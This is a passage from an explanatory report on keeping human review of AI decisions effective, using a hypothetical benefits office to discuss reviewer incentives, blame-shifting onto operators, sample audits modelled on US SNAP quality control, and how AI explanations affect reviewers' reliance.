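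Small penalties may be part of the explanation. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the American lawyers' cases, and the median was $3,000. If checking a filing takes an hour for which a lawyer could charge $300, a $3,000 fine makes checking worthwhile only if an unchecked filing has more than a 10% chance of leading to one. A few lawyers have paid far more, up to about $110,000, and public embarrassment or suspension can hurt more than any fine. Many lawyers therefore have good reason to check anyway, though a lawyer in a hurry may not think about any of this.

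Courts also consider what lawyers do after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. The benefits office could also be more lenient with officers who report their mistakes. If it punished them as severely as officers who hid their mistakes, officers would report fewer of them.

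### Why rewards for accuracy stop working

Better AI makes reviewers more expensive to motivate. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. When the AI is seldom wrong, a reviewer who does nothing gets nearly the same results as a diligent one, so paying for good results gives reviewers little reason to work hard.

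A simple case shows how quickly the cost rises. Here *p* is the AI error rate and *e*, unlike in the earlier formulas, is the officer's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1. Effort is also the officer's catch rate, so an officer with *e* = 0.5 catches half of the AI's errors. The office pays a reward *R* for each correct decision, and effort costs the officer *e*²/2. A decision is correct if the AI was right, or if it was wrong and the officer caught the error, so the officer can expect to gain

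*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2

from each claim. A little more effort raises the expected reward at the rate *Rp* and raises the cost at the rate *e*. The officer therefore works harder until the two are equal, at *e* = *Rp*. To keep effort at 0.5, the office has to pay *R* = 0.5/*p*:

| AI error rate | Reward needed per correct decision | The same in pounds, if this effort costs the officer the equivalent of £1 a claim |
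|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | £40 |
| 2% | 25 | £200 |
| 1% | 50 | £400 |
| 0.1% | 500 | £4,000 |

With an AI error rate of 2%, the benefits office would pay £200 for each of 9,900 correct decisions, or £1.98 million a month. The AI would have got 9,800 of them right by itself, so the office would in effect pay £19,800 for each of the 100 errors caught.

Checking a random sample of ordinary claims does not avoid this cost. Suppose the office re-examines 5% of claims and pays only for those it finds correct. The officer now has one chance in 20 of being paid for a claim, so the reward must be 20 times larger, at £4,000, and the total bill is still £1.98 million. The office does less checking but saves nothing on pay, because 98 of every 100 claims it samples would have been right without any effort from the officer.

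More elaborate payment rules don't solve the problem either. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether the final decisions are correct, the cost of maintaining any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI error rate approaches zero. The proof covers random checks, bonuses for a high overall score and payments for agreeing with other reviewers. Some rules could still be much cheaper than a flat reward. When the AI error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the flat reward has to rise a hundredfold, but the minimum cost that Yin and colleagues derive for people who value every pound equally only triples. They do not show that any rule achieves this minimum.

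Their proof also assumes that pay cannot be negative. If the benefits office could fine officers for wrong decisions instead of rewarding them for correct ones, a fine of £200 would produce the same effort at an AI error rate of 2%, and the office would collect it only when a decision was wrong. But the fine has to rise as errors become rarer or harder to discover. With an AI error rate of 0.1%, and only one wrong decision in 20 discovered, it would have to be £80,000. Even an officer who works as hard as the office wants misses half of the AI's errors in this example, so the fine would often fall on someone who had done the job properly. Few people would accept such a job without much higher pay.

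Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research describes three ways an organisation might respond. It could delay adopting better AI, give up on human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that gives its reviewers more errors to catch. A more attractive option is an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If the benefits AI made nearly all its mistakes on claims from self-employed people, officers could concentrate on those claims, where mistakes would be common enough to justify the effort.

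### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them. In a small, random share of cases, the organisation shows the reviewer a wrong recommendation. It already knows the right answer in these cases and pays a bonus when the reviewer gives it.

In the simple case, if the office plants errors in 5% of claims and pays a bonus of 10 (£80) for each one caught, the officer's effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, whatever the AI's error rate. Because officers cannot tell planted errors from real ones, they have to check every claim equally carefully, so they also catch half of the real errors. The office would plant 500 errors a month and its officers would catch 250, so the bonuses would cost £20,000 instead of £1.98 million. The office would also have to keep the 250 missed planted errors from reaching claimants.

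The office could pay a bounty for each real error that an officer corrects. Yin and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because a bounty depends on whether the AI was wrong and not just on whether the final decision is right. In theory, the bounties would cost the same £20,000 a month at any AI error rate. At 2%, the office would pay £200 for each of 100 catches. But if the error rate fell to 0.1%, the bounty would be £4,000 and an officer would earn one about every three and a half months, which is more like a lottery than a wage. Officers who discovered a recurring fault would also have a reason to keep it secret so they could go on collecting bounties. With planted errors, an officer would earn about 15 bonuses a month of £80 each, and the office would learn how many errors each officer misses.

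The simple model leaves out false alarms because it assumes that effort corrects wrong recommendations and never damages right ones. If the only choices are to grant or refuse a claim, an officer could collect every bonus by reversing every recommendation. The office would therefore have to deduct something for changing a correct recommendation, which it could do by also including some recommendations it knows are correct.

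Yin and colleagues apply their scheme to data labelling, in which people correct an AI's labels so that an organisation can estimate, for example, the share of voters who approve of a politician's message. Planting more errors makes people work harder but leaves less of the budget for real cases. If each case costs a fixed fee of 1, the bonus is 10 and planting costs almost nothing, the best share of planted errors is about 9%. The organisation should also send people more of the cases on which it expects the AI to be furthest from the truth. In tests, this method needed roughly 80% less money than the alternatives on survey answers, and 70% less on protein data, for equally precise estimates. But Yin and colleagues assumed that reviewers respond to pay exactly as in the simple case, so the tests did not check whether real people do.

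### What if reviewers care about the work?

The calculations so far treat the officer as purely selfish, but most people who work in benefits offices presumably care about claimants. If an officer values a correct decision for the claimant's sake, that value adds to *R*, and the formula still multiplies the total by the AI error rate. So even an officer who cares about claimants but thinks only about results has less reason to check as errors become rarer.

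An officer who believes in doing the job properly values checking even when it finds no error. If *m* is that value, effort becomes *Rp* + *m*, and *m* does not shrink as the AI improves. With *m* = 0.5, the officer would catch half of the errors without any reward, at any AI error rate. This supports process accountability, since asking officers how they reviewed a claim also gives them a reason to check that does not depend on finding an error. The behavior of the pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation is consistent with this. Wharton's summary warns that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when the AI rarely fails, but nobody seems to have measured how much they help.

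Yin and colleagues also assume that an employer cannot observe effort. An office can observe some of it by recording which documents an officer opened and for how long, but it cannot tell whether the officer was thinking about them.

People respond to payment, but not always as intended. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) begins with a model in which a rational person accepts an AI's answer even when their own would be slightly more accurate, because working it out takes effort. For example, if the effort counts as a loss of 1 and being right rather than wrong is worth 20, the person will do the work only if it makes them at least 5 percentage points more accurate than the AI. Higher stakes lower this threshold, which is one reason to expect consequences to improve review.

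They then had 180 people identify 30 distorted images with an AI's help in five minutes. For each image, participants either accepted the AI's answer or worked it out themselves. All could earn up to £1.80, but under different rules:

- One group got 6p for every correct answer.
- Another got 3p for every correct answer, plus 3p if they had worked it out themselves.
- A third also got 3p for every correct answer, plus 6p for working it out themselves, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

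The targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the results. The flat bonus led people to chase the extra money, which made them less accurate. A benefits office could use a similar targeted bonus, but it would not help with recommendations that were confident but wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

Accountability can also be unfair to the person who signs. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

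In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and a few months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The board found that the crash probably happened because Vasquez was distracted by her phone, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to stop them becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received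 three years' probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, since she could have braked if she had been watching the road. But people predictably get bored when they have to watch, alone, a car that nearly always drives itself, and only Uber could change the braking system or put a second person back in the car.

Reviewers of documents can end up in the same position. eDiscovery Today's *Human in the Loop Is Not Enough* quotes the legal writer Jerry Lawson as saying that human review is sometimes "more like a liability arrangement" than a safety mechanism. If the benefits office gave one officer all 10,000 claims, the officer would have to sign every one with only 53 seconds for each. Claimants would have someone to blame, but most of the 200 errors would remain. The office might feel less pressure to fix the AI, because each complaint would look like the officer's failure.

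### Sharing responsibility

One remedy is to make the employer and the developer liable as well. In *Mata v. Avianca* the judge made the law firm and its two lawyers jointly liable for the fine, which gives firms a financial reason to set up proper checks. The American Bar Association tells managing lawyers to establish clear policies on AI. These rules don't cover the company that built the AI, but a customer can make that company liable by contract. The benefits office could require its supplier to pay compensation whenever the AI's error rate exceeds 2%. The supplier can correct a fault for every claimant at once, instead of one claim at a time as an officer must.

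Each party may leave the checking to the others. Giving each one a separate duty reduces this risk. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, and duties could be divided the same way. The officer would answer for how they reviewed a claim, the manager for giving officers enough time, and the supplier for meeting the AI error rate it had promised.

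Another remedy is to hold people responsible only for what they had the power and time to do. An officer who lacks the time, information or authority for a proper review should not have to sign as though they had examined the whole claim. One officer can properly review 588 claims a month. If the benefits office can afford only one, that officer should answer for those 588, and a manager should put their name to the decision to let the AI handle the other 9,412.

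## Checking a sample of decisions at intervals

An office that lets an AI decide most claims without an officer still needs to know how many of those decisions are wrong, which it can estimate by reassessing a small sample. If the benefits office checks 300 of a month's 10,000 claims and spends 15 minutes on each, the work takes 75 hours, about half of one officer's month. Checking every claim would take 17 officers. Sampling measures how well the system is doing, but it does not meet a legal duty to have a person take part in each decision, and spot checks alone don't keep officers working hard when errors are rare.

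### From defining an error to acting on the result

The office first has to define an error. A payment that is £1 too low is wrong but may not be worth correcting, so the office might count only differences above £10 a week. It must also choose whether to judge a decision by the documents the AI had, which measures the AI, or by the claimant's real circumstances, which measures the whole benefits scheme. If a claimant never mentioned a second job, the AI's recommendation was right on the documents, but the payment is still wrong.

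Next, the office lists every decision that the sample should represent, including refusals, which are easy to forget because the office pays those claimants nothing and has closed their files. It then has to select claims at random, for example by picking a random starting point among the first 33 claims on the list and taking every 33rd claim from there. The office must not replace a sampled claim because its file is missing or the claimant is hard to reach, since such claims may go wrong more often than the rest.

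An officer who did not handle the claim then decides it again, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the original outcome. The radiologists in the mammography experiment often adopted wrong suggestions, so a checker who starts from the AI's answer would probably undercount its errors. The office compares the two answers only after the checker has recorded theirs. If the answers differ, a second officer works out which is right, because the mistake may be the checker's.

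The estimated error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of claims checked, so 6 errors in 300 claims give 2%. The office should decide beforehand what result would make it act, because a manager who chooses the threshold after seeing the result can find a reason to excuse a high count. Suppose the office investigates whenever a sample contains 11 or more errors. If the true rate is still 2%, chance alone will produce such a sample in about one month in 25. If the rate has doubled to 4%, the office has a 66% chance of investigating in the first month and an 88% chance of doing so within two.

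### How many claims to check

Suppose that the AI has a particular fault, such as misreading the payslips of one large employer, and that it affects a share *p* of claims. A claim drawn at random escapes the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* claims in a sample escape it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that the sample includes at least one affected claim is therefore

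1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A sample that includes an affected claim reveals the error only if the checker notices it. If checkers have a catch rate *c*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *cp*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The last column of the table uses the 44% catch rate of the experts in the teaching-video study. Officers who decide each claim afresh could well catch more errors.

| Share of claims affected | Claims affected each month | Chance that 300 claims include one | Chance that a checker also notices one |
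|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 99.8% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 78% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% | 12% |

If a fault affects a share *p* of claims, the office needs a sample of about 3/*p* to have a 95% chance of including an affected claim. For a fault that affects 0.1% of claims, that is 3,000. The office actually needs about 2,600, because it has only 10,000 claims and never draws the same one twice. If the checkers catch 44% of errors, it needs about 5,900 to have the same chance of catching the fault. Sampling is therefore a poor way to look for rare faults, because the office would have to review most of its claims to find a fault that affects ten people a month.

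A single error looks like an isolated slip, so checkers may need to see several before they suspect a pattern. If a fault affects 2% of claims, a sample of 300 has a 94% chance of including at least three affected claims. If checkers catch only 44% of the errors in the sample, the chance that they notice at least three falls to 49%.

An estimated error rate has a margin of error, because another 300 claims would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin is

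1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*)

where *e* is now the estimated error rate. For 2% and 300 claims this is 1.6 percentage points, a range of 0.4% to 3.6%. The formula is rough when a sample contains only six errors, and an exact calculation gives 0.7% to 4.3%. So the office would know only that the AI gets somewhere between 70 and 430 claims wrong each month. Halving the margin takes four times as many claims, which the office could get by pooling four monthly samples if nothing important has changed in the meantime.

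Checking more claims gives the office a more precise estimate of the error rate, but it does not correct for the checkers' own mistakes. If they miss 56% of errors, a true error rate of 2% will appear to be 0.9%. If they also object to 10% of correct decisions, as the video experts did, and nobody settles the disagreements, it will appear to be 10.7%.

### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

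In a simple random sample, every claim has the same chance of selection. The sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate for the whole caseload but contains few claims of any unusual kind. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 claims come from self-employed people, and the AI gets 11% of those wrong and 1% of the rest. That makes 110 errors among the self-employed and 90 among the rest, or 200 in total. A random sample of 300 would include about 30 claims from self-employed people and perhaps three of the errors on such claims. The margin of error for that group would be about 11 percentage points either way, too wide to show that the AI gets more of their claims wrong.

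A stratified sample divides the claims into groups and draws a chosen number from each. If the office draws 150 self-employed claimants and 150 others, the margin of error for the self-employed shrinks to 5 points. To estimate the overall error rate, the office must weight each group's rate by its share of all claims. The self-employed make up one-tenth of claims and have an error rate of 11%, compared with 1% for the others, so the weighted estimate is 2%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 6%. In this example, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample of the same size.

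Yorke (2026) used this method in *Beyond accuracy* to test how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sorts questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. Less than 1% of these questions are about culture, so a random sample would have contained hardly any of them. Yorke took all 15 culture questions and 60 from each of 19 larger topics, then weighted them to estimate each topic's share.

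A risk-based sample selects the claims most likely to have been decided wrongly, such as those with large awards or those on which the AI reports low confidence, so it finds more errors per hour of checking. But if the office checks only the 300 riskiest claims and finds 60 errors, it cannot tell whether the other 9,700 contain 14 errors or 1,400. It can estimate the overall error rate only if every claim has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

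| Sample | What it estimates well | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The error rate of the whole caseload | Error rates in small groups, and rare faults |
| Stratified | Error rates in the groups chosen in advance, and the overall rate after weighting | Problems in small groups that nobody thought to separate |
| Risk-based | How many of the suspicious claims are wrong | The overall error rate, and errors in claims that look safe |

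If an office checks only the decisions that a person or a system has flagged, it never sees the unflagged errors and may conclude that there are none. In Yorke's experiment, eight versions of the system, which used the same model with different instructions and settings, classified about 1,200 questions by topic. On 191 questions, all eight chose the same topic, and it differed from the one that human coders had chosen. Sending a question to a person whenever the versions disagree would be a reasonable rule, but it would have flagged none of these.

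Those 191 questions make up more than half of the default version's errors. Leaving out the questions on which the versions disagreed raised that version's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers. Flagging answers by a confidence score was no more dependable, because the same cut-off sent anywhere from 0.9% to 41.0% of them for human review, depending on the version. The topic of some of the 191 may be debatable, since Yorke counted the human coders' choice as correct. Checking only the questions on which the versions disagreed would not have settled that either.

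### Drift and unequal error rates

An AI system's accuracy can change while the system stays the same. This can happen when employers adopt a new payslip format, or when a change in the law brings in claimants unlike those the developer tested the system on. This is called drift. It is hard to notice from individual claims, but a series of monthly samples can reveal it.

Slow drift still takes time to detect. If the AI error rate crept up from 2% to 3%, each monthly sample would have only a 29% chance of reaching the office's threshold of 11 errors. The office should therefore also track the running total of errors over several months, which would reveal the increase sooner than judging each sample separately.

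A sample can also reveal that the AI serves one group worse than another. A difference in refusal rates doesn't prove this, because a larger share of one group may qualify. Once checkers have reassessed a sample from each group, the office can compare error rates instead. It should count wrong refusals and wrong awards separately, because an AI that wrongly refuses 2% of one group and overpays 2% of another has the same error rate for both, though only the errors in the first group leave people without money they need.

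The office can only compare groups that it can identify. It will know who is self-employed, but it may not record ethnicity or disability, and collecting such data just for the check raises privacy questions. Even where it has the data, it needs to oversample small groups. The West Virginia Office of Inspector General faces the same limit when it breaks down its sample of food-assistance cases by local office, and it warns that the numbers are too small to support more than general conclusions.

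### What late detection costs

A fault that affects 2% of claims produces 200 wrong decisions a month. If it appears just after a quarterly check, the office will make up to 600 wrong decisions before the next check finds it. A quarterly sample of 300 would contain about six of them. The office can correct those six, but the people affected by the other 594 may never learn that anything was wrong. Some will have borrowed money or fallen behind with the rent by the time the office finds the fault.

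The office can reach more of the people affected by the AI's errors if it keeps good records. Once it knows that the AI misreads one employer's payslips, it can search for every past claim that included a payslip from that employer. This works only when the errors share a recognisable cause. For scattered errors, the office can only use the sample to estimate how many people it has failed.

Checking more often helps the office find faults sooner, even if it checks no more claims in total. A monthly sample of 100 claims takes as much work as a quarterly sample of 300, and has an 87% chance of including at least one claim affected by a fault that occurs in 2% of claims. The office would probably discover such a fault after one month instead of three, although each monthly estimate would be less precise.

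The office could also run an extra check when something changes. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, a practitioner's opinion piece published by Insurance Thought Leadership, suggests one after a significant change to the model or its data, a jump in overrides or complaints, or a move into a new kind of case. This is sensible because a new version of the AI can introduce a fault on the day the office installs it.

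### Quality control in US food assistance

For more than forty years, the United States has checked samples of decisions in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. State agencies decide who qualifies and for how much, but the federal government has historically paid for the benefits, so it wants to know how accurate those decisions are. The check counts errors by caseworkers, computers and claimants. According to *SNAP Quality Control*, an overview by the US Department of Agriculture, states review about 50,000 cases a year.

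*§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets the rules for drawing the sample. A state with at least 60,000 participating households normally reviews 2,400 a year. It may review as few as 1,020 if it promises not to challenge the result on the grounds that the sample was small. The state draws about a twelfth of the sample each month, usually by taking every *k*th household after a random start, and may not substitute one household for another. Even with the larger sample, it reviews at most one household in 300 in any month.

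Each review is far more thorough than 15 minutes with a file. Under eCFR's *§ 275.12 Review of active cases*, the reviewer reads the case record, interviews the household, usually in person, and confirms doubtful facts with outside sources such as banks and payroll records. The reviewer can see the original decision in the case record, but the interview and outside evidence partly make up for this, since they can turn up facts that the caseworker never had. According to the State of Oregon's *SNAP Quality Control Reviews*, reviewers there are also a separate team from the staff who deal with claims.

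The payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the total benefits paid, so the two kinds of error do not cancel out. Discrepancies up to a set limit, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024, don't count. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* gives the state's figures for that year, before any federal adjustment. Reviewers found errors in 210 of 1,054 cases, or 20%. The errors totaled $52,721 of the $364,521 in the sample, a payment error rate of 14.5%.

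Federal staff then check the checkers. eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring* has them re-review about 400 of a large state's sampled cases, and an arbitrator who took no part in the re-review settles disputes. eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance* contains the formula that combines the two sets of findings:

*y*′ = *y* + *b*(*X* − *x*)

Here *y* is the average overpayment federal staff found in the re-reviewed cases, *x* is the average the state found in the same cases, and *X* is the state's average for its full sample. The number *b* measures how closely federal findings follow the state's. Suppose federal staff found an average of $30 in the re-reviewed cases, the state found $25 in the same cases, the state's full sample averaged $24, and *b* is 0.9. The corrected average is 30 + 0.9 × (24 − 25), or $29.10. The same formula applies to underpayments.

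The benefits office could use this idea to correct for its checkers' mistakes. Its officers would check 300 claims quickly, and an expert would investigate perhaps 50 of them in depth to measure how inaccurate the quick checks were. With an error rate of 2%, however, those 50 claims would contain only about one error, so the office would need to pool many months of expert checks to make the correction reliable.

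States must correct the errors they find by paying households what they are owed or recovering overpayments, but households outside the sample get no such correction. The national results also take time. USDA (2026) announced the national error rate for fiscal year 2025, 10.62% or $10.1 billion in wrong payments, on 24 June 2026, about 20 months after that year began. States see their own reviewers' findings sooner.

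#### Penalties based on an estimate

For many years, the penalty rule allowed for sampling error. A state became liable only if, two years in a row, there was a 95% probability that its error rate was more than 105% of the national rate. It then owed a tenth of its benefit spending multiplied by the amount by which its error rate exceeded 6%. A state that paid out $1 billion with a 12% error rate would have owed $6 million.

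A 2025 law added a much larger charge with a fixed threshold. States with an error rate of 6% or more must pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of their benefits, in most cases from October 2027. A state that pays out $1 billion would owe nothing at 5.9% and at least $50 million at 6%, although the difference in wrong payments is only $1 million. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* reports a rate of 5.9%, which a slightly different sample of households could have raised to 6%.

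*The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) finds that the charges will fluctuate considerably from year to year by chance alone. This is a strong objection to the threshold but not to sampling, because the older rule used the same kind of estimate and required statistical confidence before imposing a penalty.

Congress may postpone the charge. Henderson (2026), in *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years*, reports that negotiators released a bill on 6 December 2026 that would give states two more years. Many states have asked for more time to fix their errors, according to Marketplace's *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (2026). Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, opposes a delay because it would let states with high error rates keep charging federal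 taxpayers for wrong payments.

Large penalties also give agencies a reason to tamper with the sample. USDA found problems with the quality of the data in 2014. It suspended error rates for fiscal years 2015 and 2016 while it examined the systems in all 50 states (USDA, 2018). Three state agencies accused of falsifying their data reached settlements with the Department of Justice in fiscal year 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*. If an office's budget or reputation depends on its sample, someone outside the office should review part of that sample again.

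The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits. States draw a separate sample of refusals, suspensions and terminations, normally at least 800 a year in large states. The national error rate for these was 43.81% in fiscal year 2024, according to a table from North Carolina's health department, NCDHHS. An unclear notice counts as an error even if the refusal was right, according to the New Mexico report, so this rate is not the share of people who should have received benefits. An office that sampled only its awards would miss all of these errors.

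### Simulating AI-assisted checks

Researchers can also use SNAP's samples to estimate how well other kinds of checks would work. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used them to simulate ways of choosing which cases an experienced reviewer should check again before the state pays. Checking at that stage could prevent wrong payments instead of only counting them.

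One method uses a statistical model, trained on the 2022 and 2023 samples, to rank the 2024 cases by their risk of error. The simulated reviewer starts with the riskiest case and checks selected parts of it, such as earned income. Chohlas-Wood assumed that each part takes 10 minutes to check and that the reviewer has a 50% chance of correcting any errors in it.

In the other method, a language model reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a payslip. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the model flags 80% of the errors visible in the file and that 80% of its flags are right. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors flagged. Flagging and correction together remove 64% of visible errors. The model cannot flag a job that the household never disclosed, because the file contains no evidence of it.

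Of the 48 mainland states and Washington, DC, 27 started at or above the 6% threshold. Risk ranking brought 25 of them below it, and AI flags alone brought 19 below it. A combined method, in which reviewers check the flagged cases first and then search unflagged cases in order of risk, brought 26 below it. Where both risk ranking and the combined method succeeded, risk ranking typically took reviewers about seven times as long.

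California and Massachusetts show why the results differ. In California, AI flags quickly brought the simulated rate below 6%, while risk ranking needed about ten times as much staff time to do the same. In Massachusetts, the rate was still above 6% after every error the AI could detect had been found, and only searches of unflagged cases could lower it further. The number of states that AI flags alone could bring below 6% ranged from 14 to 27, depending heavily on which errors the AI could detect.

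The simulation did not test a real AI tool. AI flags did better largely because it assumed that checking one is twice as fast as an ordinary search and more likely to succeed, though the combined method remained cheaper in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions one at a time. The costs don't include building the system. The data also contain no refused applicants, so the simulation can't show whether such checks would reduce wrongful refusals, or whether false flags would delay payments and lead to more requests for documents.

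All these estimates depend on a random sample of cases that reviewers had investigated in depth. If states had checked only suspicious cases, Chohlas-Wood could not have known how many errors leave no trace in the file.

### When decisions outnumber checkers

Organisations can increase the number of AI decisions much faster than they can hire people to check them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this among the main barriers to monitoring. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It records what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how far monitoring has fallen behind.

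The workshop participants also mentioned the cost of human review and a shortage of cases with known right answers. After a system goes into use, those answers are often late, expensive or missing. Participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. They had not agreed on how often to check (one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?") or whether to check on a schedule or in response to events.

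The insurance article gives an example of the staffing problem. An insurer's AI goes from making 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size, so people review a smaller share. The smaller share matters little if the aim is to estimate an error rate, because precision depends mostly on the number of cases checked. If the benefits office grew to 50,000 claims a month, a sample of 300 would still give a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points.

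After the growth, a fault in 0.1% of claims would harm 50 claimants a month instead of ten, and a sample of 300 would still have only a 26% chance of including any of them. An office that grows fivefold should therefore check more claims, even though its estimate of the error rate is no less accurate than before.

Some workshop participants asked how to combine human checks with a second AI that evaluates the first one's output. The second AI could check all 50,000 claims, but it may share the first system's mistakes, just as Yorke's eight versions of one model shared mistakes on 191 questions. The office would still need people to reassess a random sample, including claims on which both systems agree.

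## Ways to help reviewers see errors

The benefits office decides what officers see on their screens and in what order, whether they read every claim or only a sample. Some aids that researchers have tested help reviewers find mistakes, while others mainly make them agree with the AI more often.

### Written explanations

A written explanation is supposed to let the officer test the AI's reasoning. If the AI proposes refusing a claim because the claimant has a second job, the officer can look for that job in the file.

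*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving reviewers reasons improves their decisions. In the Harvard-led experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals and made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject them. Some worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation alone, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but adding reasons did not improve decisions further.

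A 2026 version of the paper is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators who saw the AI's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without reasons, compared with 54% for those who never saw it. The reasons had the most effect when the AI recommended rejection, making evaluators more likely to follow it and to reject proposals that a panel of four experts wanted to keep. In the benefits office, the equivalent mistake would be accepting a well-argued refusal of someone who qualifies.

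The panel's verdicts were opinions, since nobody yet knew which innovations would succeed. An early proposal also contains few facts to check a reason against. A benefits file contains more of them, so officers might resist a bad argument better than these evaluators did.

An AI's explanation helps a reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones only if it looks worse when the AI is wrong. Language models can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as well as a right one. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), one model classified skin images and a second, GPT-4V, explained the result. When the first model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the second described the mole's shape, colour and border in terms that fitted melanoma. In signal detection terms, such an explanation makes reviewers less ready to object without increasing their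 sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
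| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction with a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Because the AI was usually right, people were about 3 points more accurate overall with explanations than with predictions alone, even though the explanations made them worse at catching the AI's errors. An office that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that explanations improve review. But people with AI help were right 76% of the time on average, compared with 83% for the AI alone, so they would have been more accurate if they had always agreed with it.

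The study also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong AI suggestions hardly changed their accuracy. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors, but that may overstate the result. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, so they had few right answers to lose. Medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did in the same task, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. The doctors also improved most when the AI gave predictions without explanations, though the advantage over written explanations could be due to chance.

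Explanations did help in another experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), where 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately when they saw explanations as well as the AI's predictions. Experienced dermatologists gained no more than the others. As specialists, the participants could all compare each explanation with the image.

People also have to want to read the explanation. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Helena Vasconcelos says people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task. If the AI writes two pages about a claim that takes five minutes to assess, the officer has little reason to read them.

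Reviewers may avoid an explanation because of what it might reveal. In Chan's (2026) *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants played lenders who received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants overrode it more often. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. Explanations can therefore expose bad reasons that a score alone hides, but officers may avoid them if their office rewards them for following the score.

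### Asking for the reviewer's own judgement first

An office can hide the AI's recommendation until the officer has recorded a decision. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Hiding the recommendation should keep it from determining what the officer looks for.

Earlier research gave the idea some support. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes Harvard experiments by Zana Buçinca in which forcing functions most helped people who already liked to reason things through. It also warns that users tend to abandon demanding systems when decisions are routine. In the experiment on New York flats, seeing the formula's workings did no harm when people had first estimated each price themselves.

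Xu and colleagues compared the two orders directly. In half of the design, people answered alone and then revised with the AI's help, while in the other half they answered with the AI's help and then reconsidered with its answer hidden. In the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, seeing the AI first made clinicians "noticeably more likely to defer to it", according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the preprint, the share of deferential doctors rose by 19 percentage points among those who received written explanations.

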